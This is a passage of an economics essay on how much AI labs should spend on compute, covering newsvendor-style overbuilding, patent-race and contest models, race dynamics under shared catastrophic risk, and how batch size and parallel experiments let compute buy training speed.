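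SpaceX found a buyer because Anthropic badly needed compute. But a company is left with a surplus when demand is lower than it expected, and if demand for AI falls short for one company, it will probably fall short for the others too. They would then all be trying to rent out spare machines at once. The newsvendor rule should therefore use the resale value in that slump, not the value in a boom like 2026.

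Suppose a company assumes that a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, because it expects to rent out most of its idle machines. If a slump would triple the assumed cost of each idle machine, the two costs are equal and the company should build only enough to meet the median forecast of demand. In the long-tailed forecast, that cuts its plan from 14 gigawatts to 8.

Waiting for the market to recover may not help much, because the idle chips would face newer competitors. After two more years of the growth in chip sales that You estimates, new chips would be adding computing power about six times as fast as when the slump began. (A long slump would presumably slow this growth, which would give owners of old chips some relief.)

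### The danger of being a year early

Amodei has described the opposite risk. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a lab has to order compute a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. If it assumed revenue would keep growing tenfold a year and bought compute to match, but the growth came just a year late, it would go bankrupt.

Fast growth makes a shortage of compute expensive, but it also makes a mistake about timing far more dangerous. Suppose a lab with revenue of $10 billion expects $100 billion next year and commits to spending $50 billion on compute. (The proportion is realistic, since Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026.) If the growth comes a year late, the lab owes $50 billion and has only $10 billion coming in. A lab that expected its revenue to double would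 have committed $10 billion, and after the same delay it could still cover its compute bill, though nothing else.

The basic newsvendor rule assumes that the hundredth spare unit is no worse than the first. That is reasonable for a company with plenty of other income. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI succeeding, whereas it was an open question how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its committed compute regardless of how much its customers use. The last few spare units could bankrupt a lab in that position, so it should build less than the basic rule suggests.

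Amodei seemed to share this caution in December 2025, when he said "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center," as Fortune reports. Ten months later, Anthropic disclosed between $542 billion and $567 billion of commitments for future compute and infrastructure, and its amended filing in November gave a much higher total. These commitments needn't be inconsistent with his remark, because Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, and a contract that looked reckless in December could look sensible by October. Still, Anthropic is now much more exposed to the mistake its chief executive warned about.

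### Customers taken from rivals

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, had already described a "cycle of competitive escalation" in which the cloud companies couldn't risk waiting to see how AI developed. He thought the remarks by Pichai and Zuckerberg in July 2024 had proved him right. He then wrote that AI capital expenditure was "driven by game theory and FOMO" (fear of missing out) rather than actual revenue or usage, NBC DFW reports. He calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of AI revenue a year to justify what it had spent on chips and data centres.

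The remarks prove less than Cahn claimed, because a company with no rivals would also build more than it expected to need if idle machines cost it less than unserved customers. It therefore matters why the company fears a shortage. Zuckerberg's worry about being "out of position" is at least partly about rivals, but a monopolist could have made Pichai's remark.

Pichai has since put more weight on customer demand. In February 2026 he pointed to surging demand for Google's cloud services and said the investment "makes sense given the economy we are seeing" (Nolan, 2026, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense*). Alphabet later raised its spending plans for the year.

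Cahn's revenue test is harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 billion at an annual rate. Other companies also sell AI, so the industry's total revenue is higher. But the four big hyperscalers' annual capital expenditure has nearly tripled since 2024, so the revenue needed to justify it must have risen well above $600 billion.

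The argument also has a problem even if every company has judged its own interests correctly. When a lab runs short of capacity, some of the customers it loses go to a competitor, which economists call business stealing. The lab counts all of the lost business as a cost, but the competitor gains much of it, so the two companies together lose less.

In *The Competitive Newsboy* (1997), Steven Lippman and Kevin McCardle modeled several sellers who choose their stock before they know the demand. They found that if every customer who finds one seller sold out tries another, competition never reduces the total stock and can increase it. Each seller orders partly to serve its own customers and partly to catch the overflow from the others.

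Suppose, as a simplified example, that a shortage costs a lab $3 for every $1 that a surplus costs, and that $2 of the $3 is profit that moves to a rival with spare machines. Each lab on its own will build to the 75th percentile of its forecast. Somebody who owned both labs would count only the remaining $1, treat shortages and surpluses as equally costly, and build to the median. With the even forecast, the single owner would build 8 gigawatts per lab, while separate labs would build 10 each.

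The example exaggerates the effect when every lab is short of machines, because no lab can then serve the customers another turns away, and the whole industry loses them. It also leaves out the customers, who may gain from the extra capacity through lower prices and shorter waits, so spending that is wasteful for the companies isn't necessarily wasteful for everyone. But the example shows why "building too little costs us more" can be true for each company and false for all of them together. Formal models of races extend this idea by having each company anticipate what the others will buy.

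### Does calling it a race make it worse?

A company's estimate of what a shortage of compute would cost depends partly on how its managers describe their situation. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is seriously racing. They worried that it would crowd out careful discussion of how to develop AI well, and that it might start a real race. They preferred to present AI as something countries and companies could develop together for shared benefit.

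Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote mainly about safety and conflict between states, and they made an argument without measuring an effect. But the mechanism could also apply to budgets. If managers come to believe that only one company can win, they might raise their estimate of Cu from three times Co to six times Co without learning anything new about customers. In the earlier examples, that change costs $33 billion or $190 billion. Rivals then see the extra orders and may raise their own estimates.

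People who want money also have a reason to exaggerate the danger of losing. When Musk warned OpenAI's founders in 2018 that they were certain to fail against Google, he was proposing to merge the lab into Tesla. They turned him down, and OpenAI released a popular chatbot before Google did.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They paired participants online and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

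The player who was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2, but Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. For someone who always chose Unsafe, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their appetite for risk in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices. When the researchers later added a version with a 10% maximum risk, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

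The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so roughly 65% to 70% of the time.

The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers warn that none of these associations establishes cause and effect.

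It would be a stretch to apply these results to data centres. The players didn't have to buy capacity or forecast demand, and going faster cost them no money up front. They were also individuals playing for a few pounds, not boards answering to lenders. Every pair was in a race and read the same talk of supremacy, so there was no comparison group to show what effect the rivalry or the wording had. Researchers could test the wording by keeping the payoffs fixed and telling only half of the players that the game was a race. To learn about investment, they would have to make players pay for speed before knowing whether anyone wanted the product.

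## What do economic models say about spending in a race?

How much a lab should spend on speed depends on how fast its rivals are moving, and the same is true for each rival. Economists have studied such races since the 1970s, usually by modeling firms that compete for a patent. In their best-known model, racing firms spend more than would be best for them as a group. They may or may not spend more than would be best for everyone, and fairly modest changes to the model can make competition reduce spending.

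### A race for one prize

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled several identical firms trying to make the same discovery. The first to succeed wins a prize V, the value of the patent, and the others get nothing. Nobody knows when success will come, but a firm that spends more can expect it sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, kept most of this model but had the firms pay for research year by year and stop paying once one wins. Their version suits a lab that rents chips on short contracts.

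A firm that spends x a year succeeds at a rate h(x). If the rate is 0.5 a year, the firm has about a 4% chance of success in any one month and waits two years on average. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling x less than doubles h. The firm's rivals succeed at a combined rate a. At a discount rate r of 0.1, money that arrives in a year is worth about 10% less than money today.

Call the value of a place in the race W. Over a year, that place should earn a return of rW, like any other investment. The return consists of expected winnings (hV), minus spending (x), minus the expected loss of the place itself, which disappears when anybody succeeds:

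rW = hV − x − (h + a)W, so W = (hV − x)/(r + h + a).

Now consider one more dollar of yearly spending. It raises the success rate by a small amount, h′(x). A success brings in V, but it also ends the race, so the firm gives up a place worth W. The firm should therefore keep adding dollars until

h′(x) × (V − W) = 1.

(Lee and Wilde wrote the same condition without W, as (a + r)(Vh′ − 1) = h − xh′.)

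This condition explains why rivals make a firm spend more. A firm with no rivals has less reason to hurry, because if it doesn't succeed today, it will still face no competition tomorrow. Faster rivals raise a, which makes a place in the race worth less. The gap between V and W grows, so spending another dollar becomes worthwhile. The firm increases its spending until diminishing returns lower h′ enough for the condition to hold again.

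### A worked example

Take two equal firms with r = 0.1, and let the success rate rise with the square root of spending, h = λ√x. Set λ so that λ²V = 1, which means that a firm spending the whole value of the prize every year would succeed at a rate of 1 a year. Yearly spending is then h²V, and the condition for best spending becomes W = (1 − 2h)V. Each firm's rival succeeds at the same rate as the firm does, so a = h, and the two expressions for W give

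1 − 2h = (h − h²)/(0.1 + 2h).

The solution is h ≈ 0.36. Each firm spends about 0.13V a year.

If one owner controlled both firms, it wouldn't care which won. It would choose h to maximise their joint value, (2h − 2h²)V/(0.1 + 2h), which gives h ≈ 0.18. The table adds two more cases.

| | Yearly spending per firm | Total yearly spending | Expected wait | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, no rivals | 0.054V | 0.054V | 4.3 years | 0.54V |
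| Two firms, one owner | 0.032V | 0.064V | 2.8 years | 0.64V |
| Two firms racing | 0.129V | 0.26V | 1.4 years | 0.56V |
| Three firms racing | 0.167V | 0.50V | 0.8 years | 0.55V |

In the model, two racing firms spend four times as much a year as they would under one owner, and they halve the wait for the prize. If the prize is worth $100 billion, they spend $26 billion a year instead of $6.4 billion.

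Racing wastes less than that comparison suggests, because the firms spend at four times the rate for half as long. Their expected total spending therefore only doubles, and they get the prize earlier. Their joint value falls from $64 billion to $56 billion, a loss of about one eighth. Together they still do slightly better than a single firm with no rivals, because two laboratories have two chances at the prize and diminishing returns set in more slowly at each.

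These numbers depend on invented inputs and change a lot with the discount rate. At r = 0.5, a single owner would also be in a hurry, so racing firms would spend only about 1.7 times as much as that owner.

### Paying up front

In Loury's original version, each firm pays once, at the start, so it saves nothing if a rival wins first. Each new rival makes a firm more likely to lose the race it has paid for. Beyond two firms, each firm spends less as more enter. With the numbers above but a single payment, each firm spends 0.12V when there are two and 0.11V when there are three.

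Total spending still rises in that example, and the first success comes sooner. Loury also found that the firms spend more than would be best for them jointly. Lee and Wilde reached the same conclusion, although an extra rival affects each firm's budget differently in their model.

AI labs pay in both ways. Anthropic's spending on short-term compute resembles the yearly spending in Lee and Wilde's model, while a long-term compute commitment is more like the single payment in Loury's. A new competitor might therefore make a lab rent more chips this year but be more cautious about signing a ten-year contract. The match with Loury's model is imperfect, because after a rival releases a better AI model, the lab can still use its chips to serve customers or to try again.

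### Does a leader scare off its rivals?

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that these models don't describe a race, because no firm can pull ahead. In them, a firm that has done research for ten years has the same chance of success tomorrow as one that began this morning. When they made a firm's chance of success depend on its experience, they found that a tiny head start could end the contest.

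The argument works backwards from the end of the race. Suppose one firm alone would make money, but two would both expect to lose money if they both kept going until the discovery. Firm A starts a month before firm B, and every month of experience improves a firm's chances. If both continue, A will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile whatever B does. A won't quit after that, so B can only lose money by continuing. B can foresee this, so it drops out at the start, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as A's.

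The trailing firm stays in the race if it has a real chance of overtaking the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues modeled this by dividing the research into two stages, so that the trailing firm might get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. It can also catch up if the leader learns of the trailing firm's progress only after a delay. Both conditions seem realistic for AI, since a new training method can put a smaller lab ahead and labs keep unreleased models to themselves for months.

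When both firms stay in the race, theory generally predicts that they spend the most when they are close together. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes greater efforts than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached much the same result for a two-stage race. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), however, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

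A company with a clear lead can spend less. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the theory and evidence on competition and innovation, compares the leader to a sailing boat that blocks the wind for the boats behind. It only needs to stop the others from passing, which doesn't require more sail. But Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the follower spends more than the leader. In these, the leader can rely on the knowledge it has accumulated, while the follower works harder to catch up.

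Anthropic spent far less than OpenAI in 2025 and then began to catch up, so it looks more like the follower in Doraszelski's model than the firm that drops out.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Gilbert and David Newbery later pointed out that the monopolist may have more to gain if a newcomer would otherwise get the invention and end the monopoly. Google's history seems to fit both arguments. It was slow to release a chatbot that might replace searches, then hurried once ChatGPT threatened its advertising.

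### How people behave in contest experiments

These models assume firms that calculate perfectly. In laboratory contests, people tend to spend more than the calculation recommends.

The standard experiment works like a raffle. Players buy tickets for a single prize, and each player's chance of winning is their share of all the tickets. If four players compete for $16, the equilibrium is for each to spend $3, which means that no player can do better by changing only their own spending. Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 such experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013). In the median experiment, players spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. At that rate, the four players would spend more than $20 in total on a $16 prize.

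Some of this overspending comes from confusion, but people also seem to like winning. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, around 40% of players paid to enter a contest whose prize was worth nothing.

Experiments on races with several stages give less support to the theory of leaders and followers. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers' 1987 model and found that leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, but this may not have been because the race was close, since players generally invested more as they progressed. However, the experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that average effort was highest among tied players, as the theory predicts.

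Executives may enjoy winning too, and they spend other people's money, though lenders can refuse to fund them. The raffle experiments make overspending in a race more believable, but we can't use them to estimate how much of a $200 billion budget is overspending.

### Customers gain too

The single owner in the worked example ignored customers, who may also gain from an earlier discovery. In the example with two firms, racing produces the right amount of spending for society if the discovery is worth 3.3 times as much to everyone together as it is to the winner, which means the winner captures about 30% of the total value. If the winner captures less, the racing firms spend too little for society, even though they spend four times what would be best for them as a group.

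Innovators usually seem to capture much less than 30% of the gains from their innovations. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that they kept about 2% of the gains from technological progress in the United States between 1948 and 2001. This figure covers the whole economy over half a century, so it may be a poor guide to AI labs, but their share would have to be about 15 times as large to reach 30%.

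*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks 358 AI model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter, using weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs and can switch between them by changing a line of code.

A typical frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. But the marketplace grew so fast that the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned nearly as much as it had at launch.

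By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a lab that stopped releasing new models would lose about 87% of its share in a year, which works out to roughly 16% in the first month. They also calculate that at least three quarters of what labs spend on new versions only replaces value that competitors have made obsolete.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs invest too little. When a lab decides whether to improve its model, it ignores both the profit its rivals would lose, known as business stealing, and the benefit to customers that it can't charge for. In the latest data used to compare these effects, a typical leading lab had 27% of the market, which left 73% for it to win. Rival labs held 54 points of that. The remaining 19 points belonged to free, open-weight and minor models, whose suppliers Zhang and colleagues assume have no profits to lose. The rivals' loss is therefore 54/73, or 74%,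 of the benefit to customers that the lab can't charge for. Taking both effects into account, an improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the lab that pays for it.

The direction of this result comes largely from the assumptions. In Zhang and colleagues' model of customers' choices and labs' pricing, rivals always lose less than customers gain as long as somebody uses the outside models. The data determine only how much less. When they tried several other estimates of how customers respond to price, the ratio of the rivals' loss to the customers' gain ranged from 15% to 89%. The ratio would exceed 100% only if customers were more sensitive to price than any of their estimates suggest and profit margins were very high.

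The calculation also holds rivals' plans fixed, which is a serious omission in a study of a race. To check whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues built a game in which labs choose when to release new models. In the game, competing labs release less often than a planner who counted everyone's interests would, but more often than a cartel would. This fits the patent race well, in that labs that colluded would slow down and save money but leave their customers worse off.

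OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and the data leave out chatbot subscribers and large companies with negotiated contracts. The welfare comparison also leaves out harms to people who neither make nor buy AI.

### When competition reduces spending

Competition can also reduce the profit from building AI. In *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), an AI developer chooses how capable a system to build and pays for the energy its computing requires. Adding a second developer lowers profit margins, which makes both developers more sensitive to energy costs. This can limit expansion that depends on fossil power when the market is moderately promising, but in a very promising market, margins stay high enough for both to keep building frontier systems.

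Gui and Dai wanted to explain the use of renewable energy. Their main set-up does not reward a developer for being first, so competition works very differently in it than in a patent race. According to Gilbert, competition usually increases the incentive to innovate when the first firm to succeed gets exclusive rights, but usually reduces it when others can develop and sell the same thing, because each firm then expects a smaller share of the profits.

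No lab has exclusive rights to the idea of a better language model. If being early brought no advantage, AI would fit Gilbert's non-exclusive cases, and each lab would probably spend less as the number of competitors grew. Zhang and colleagues found a twelve-week half-life, which suggests that being early matters but also means that the advantage is brief.

### Moving first despite a shared danger

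A firm preempts a rival when it moves earlier than it would like to move first. If both firms think this way, each has reason to move slightly earlier than the other, until they have used up most of the advantage of being first.

Tan (2026) applies this idea to AGI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players each decide whether to deploy it. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. If the system is safe, with probability π, the leader gets most of a prize V and the follower gets a share S. If it is unsafe, both players lose D, whoever deployed it.

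Take a prize of 100, a cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 500 to each player, with nothing for the follower. Then:

- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 500 = −100.

The player deploys even though it expects a net loss. The expected loss of 100 from a disaster appears on both lines, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving a gain of 70 against a gain of zero. Moving first is attractive whenever the prize exceeds 12.5 (I/π), and this would still be true if the disaster were ten times worse. But the prize has to exceed 137.5 for the player to expect a net gain from deploying. Tan calls the range between the two numbers the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

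The problem is that the second line assumes that if this player waits, the rival will deploy right away with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth zero, and no sensible player would accept −30. Tan makes a similar point when he contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where holding back preserves the peace and the prospect of a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. He justifies the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. He also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, restraint can be stable if the danger is large enough compared with the advantage of going first.

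In the patent race, too, a shared loss restrains spending a little. Suppose a success by either firm imposes the same expected loss on both. Spending more brings that loss closer, and each firm would rather suffer it later. At the racing speeds in the worked example, a firm deciding whether to spend a little more counts about 12% of the shared loss. It counts about 56% of the prize, because its rival might otherwise win it.

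Restraint is easier when firms can observe and respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology whose risks may grow as it improves. Each firm weighs how fast further progress would raise its profits against the yearly risk of disaster. If progress would add 5% a year to profits and the risk is 3%, the firm continues. When the risk reaches 5%, it is willing to stop, provided that its rival stops too. Neither firm goes beyond that point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster occurs.

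*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, lets firms speed up and slow down freely. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with progress in safety, depending on what they expect of each other. When it is high enough, mutual racing is no longer stable. The level of risk matters here because one firm's restraint can change what its rival does, a possibility that Tan's comparison rules out.

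We can't use any of these models of shared danger to work out how much to spend on compute. Tan's players pay a fixed cost to deploy, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing for development. But the models help explain why someone who sincerely fears advanced AI might still pay to build it sooner.

### Which assumptions fit AI?

The case for overspending depends heavily on the winner taking the whole prize. If the loser in the worked example got a third of the prize and the winner two thirds, the two firms' combined spending would fall from 0.26V a year to about 0.060V. That is slightly less than the 0.064V a single owner would choose, because each firm can now profit from the other's success.

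The competition for AI customers so far looks much more like a race with a shared prize than a pure patent race, in which the winner takes everything. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI earned less than Anthropic but still took 37% of their combined revenue. The patent race model would fit a contest to build self-improving AI much better, if the first lab to succeed really could leave the others behind. People who disagree about whether labs are overspending often disagree about whether it could.

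Leads in AI have not lasted long. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading labs, the developer loses 40% to 50% of its capability lead within a year. This keeps followers in the race, since they can reasonably hope to overtake the leader. It also makes each win worth less, although a lab has to start preparing for the next one almost immediately. A lasting lead would have a less obvious effect on spending, because labs would spend more to win it, but once one of them had it, the others might give up and the leader could spend less.

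The division of gains and losses between the labs and everyone else is the hardest part to estimate. Labs capture only part of what their customers gain, which is the best argument that labs spend too little even in a race that looks wasteful. But the 3.3 in the worked example has to be a net figure. If haste causes accidents or makes a catastrophe more likely, that harm must be subtracted from society's gain, and the labs bear only some of it. Suppose customers and the winner together gain ten times the value of the prize. Expected harm to everyone worth seven times the prize would reduce the net gain to three times the prize, turning underspending into overspending. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the gain or the harm.

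## How does more compute buy time?

The models of racing firms assume that spending more brings faster results, with diminishing returns. AI labs can spend money to get results earlier in several ways, and returns diminish much faster for some than for others. A lab can spread one training run over more chips, run more experiments at once, start without waiting for the cost of a result to fall, or pay to have its data centres finished early.

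### Spreading one training run

In each step of a training run, the chips work through a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and make the adjustment. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so a lab can't use more chips to run several steps at once. It can use them to process a larger batch in each step. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of the right adjustment, just as a larger opinion poll gives a more reliable estimate of the vote. The lab can then make bigger adjustments, so it needs fewer steps.

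Like polls, batches have diminishing returns. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a simple formula for the trade-off:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1.

S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the amount of data it processes on the way. Smin is the fewest steps a run could need to reach that level, which requires an enormous batch. Emin is the least data it could need, which requires a tiny batch, so no run can achieve both minimums.

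If a lab trains for twice the minimum number of steps, the first bracket is 1, so the second must also be 1 and the run processes twice the minimum data. McCandlish and colleagues call the batch size at this point the *critical batch size*. If the lab cuts the steps to 1.25 times the minimum, the first bracket falls to 0.25. The second must then rise to 4, so the run processes five times the minimum data.

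The table applies the formula to a hypothetical run that takes 100 days and costs $200 million at the critical batch size. The lab adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so each step takes the same time, and the run's cost rises with the amount of data processed.

| Batch and chips, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Data, relative to minimum | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
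| One quarter | 5 | 1.25 | 250 days | $125m |
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 100 days | $200m |
| 4 times | 1.25 | 5 | 62.5 days | $500m |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 11 | 55 days | $1,100m |

Moving from the first row to the second saves 150 days at $0.5 million per day. Saving the next 37.5 days costs $8 million per day, and saving another 7.5 days after that costs $80 million per day. No amount of spending would shorten this run to less than 50 days.

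The formula also shows how a race affects the number of chips a lab should use. In this example, saving the last day costs $2 million times the square of the batch size (measured in critical batches). A lab that would pay $8 million to finish a day sooner should use twice the critical batch. If a rival's progress makes each day worth $32 million, the lab should double its chips and use four times the critical batch. The run then finishes in 62.5 days instead of 75 and costs $500 million instead of $300 million.

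Below the critical batch size, training can be sped up with little extra compute. In 2017 a team led by Priya Goyal cut the training time of an image-recognition model from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256, with no loss of accuracy, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* The faster run used only about 10% more GPU time.

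### How large can a batch be?

McCandlish and colleagues tested their formula on image recognition, language and games, and it fitted most training runs well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a very simple task to at least 10 million observations for the five-a-side version of Dota 2. They expected harder tasks to tolerate larger batches, because the examples in them have less in common. If so, frontier labs can presumably use more chips on their hardest problems. But the only language model in the study was a small one of a type that labs have since abandoned.

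*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the formula was a decent fit for modern language models of several sizes. It also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and hardly depends on model size. A lab that uses four times as much data can therefore double its batch size, but the minimum number of steps also doubles, so larger runs take longer even with unlimited chips.

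A run can also use larger batches later in training than at the start. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training two language models from copies saved at different points, trying several batch sizes each time to find the largest that did no noticeable harm. This limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When they trained a model with a batch size that followed this pattern, it took 43% fewer steps than the original run and performed slightly better.

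These two studies may disagree about very large runs. If the critical batch levels off, a lab that uses four times as much data will eventually need four times as many steps, rather than twice as many. Merrill and colleagues weren't sure whether their pattern could produce the square-root rule. Their models were small by frontier standards, with one billion and seven billion parameters.

The formula goes wrong for small batches. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that it implies a single example is the ideal batch for saving data, but in practice very small batches give worse results. His alternative treats batch size and the number of steps as separate influences on the model's errors. On one large set of training runs, it puts the best batch size for training on 100 billion tokens at about 1.1 million tokens. A lab would want a batch of that size even if it were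 in no hurry, so some of its speed involves no trade-off.

The limit also depends on the *optimizer*, the procedure that turns each batch into adjustments. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. SOAP was the best for batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens but fell to third at 2 million. According to *Turbo-Muon* (2025), a newer optimizer called Muon has a larger critical batch size than the standard optimizer. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a well-tuned small model lost almost nothing as its batch grew from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. A lab that looks for ways to use larger batches may therefore save more time than one that just buys chips for its existing method, though it will still need the chips afterwards.

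The need to move data between chips also limits how much time extra compute can save. Chips working on the same run have to exchange results, which takes up more of each step as the lab divides the work more finely. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modeled a three-month run on the hardware of the time. They estimated that chips would start to spend much of their time waiting once the run exceeded about 10^28 calculations, roughly a hundred times the largest run then known, and that a run above 10^31 could not finish in three months. These are theoretical estimates, and larger batches or faster connections between chips would raise the limits.

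Labs can also choose a model that is quicker to train. Bergsma and colleagues calculated that a lab in a hurry often does best with a smaller model and more data than it would use to minimise cost, because more data permits a larger batch and a smaller model makes each step quicker. A large model trained on less data would be faster if the lab could split the model across chips without losing time, but real systems fall somewhere between these two cases.

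### Why practice is harder to speed up than reading

Labs now do much of their training by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The model has to produce its answers before it can learn from them, and it writes each answer one token at a time. More chips can produce more answers at once, but they do little to reduce the time the longest answer takes.

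*SortedRL* (2026) reports that a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate one round of answers. At that rate, a thousand rounds run one after another take 10 to 14 days, not counting the time the model spends learning from the answers. Rounds must take much longer when the tasks require an AI agent to work for hours.

Li and colleagues at Tencent looked for the point where larger batches stop helping in this kind of training. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. When they adjusted the step size to suit the batch, the model learned about equally well from the same number of answers in batches of 64 to 1,024 problems. It learned less from that number in batches of 2,048 and 4,096. Within the useful range, larger batches kept the chips busier, which cut the time to reach a target by up to 29% on the same chips.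 When the team doubled the batch without adjusting the step size, the model needed 67% more answers and the run took longer.

### Running experiments side by side

Most research compute goes to work that comes before the final training run, so a lab can save time there too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, later used the share-listing documents of two Chinese developers to check whether this split was typical.

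| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

The two companies disclosed their total spending but not the cost of each run, so Denain and Wu started from estimates of how many calculations each model's training required. They converted these to dollars by assuming that chips cost between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour and ran at 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed during training (less in reinforcement learning). They matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development before releasing it.

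The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending. Denain and Wu's 90% range for that model runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the company's total still includes whatever it spent on Hailuo research.

The shares measure money rather than calculations, and experiments probably leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Besides experiments, the other 77% to 90% includes generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Still, the final run would have to cost several times the estimate to take up most of OpenAI's research budget.

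These shares don't measure how much of the development time goes to experiments. If a lab runs its experiments in parallel beforehand, the final run could account for a tenth of the spending but take a quarter of the year. Still, a lab that wants its next model sooner has a lot to gain from speeding up the experiments.

Running experiments in parallel can save time at little extra cost. Twelve independent one-month experiments take a year on one cluster of chips but only a month on twelve clusters. If the lab can rent by the month and would have run all twelve experiments anyway, it pays for twelve cluster-months either way, and running them in parallel saves eleven months.

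Running experiments all at once often takes more compute than running them in turn, because the first results show which experiments are worth doing next. Suppose a researcher wants the best of 15 settings, and each month-long experiment shows whether the best setting is higher than, lower than or the same as the one tried. If she tries the middle setting, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, she needs at most three experiments, which take three months. To be sure of an answer in one month, she has to try every second setting at once, which takes seven experiments. With 31 settings, she needs at most four experiments in turn, or 15 at once. So the compute needed to get an answer in one month roughly doubles with each extra month that running the experiments in turn would take.

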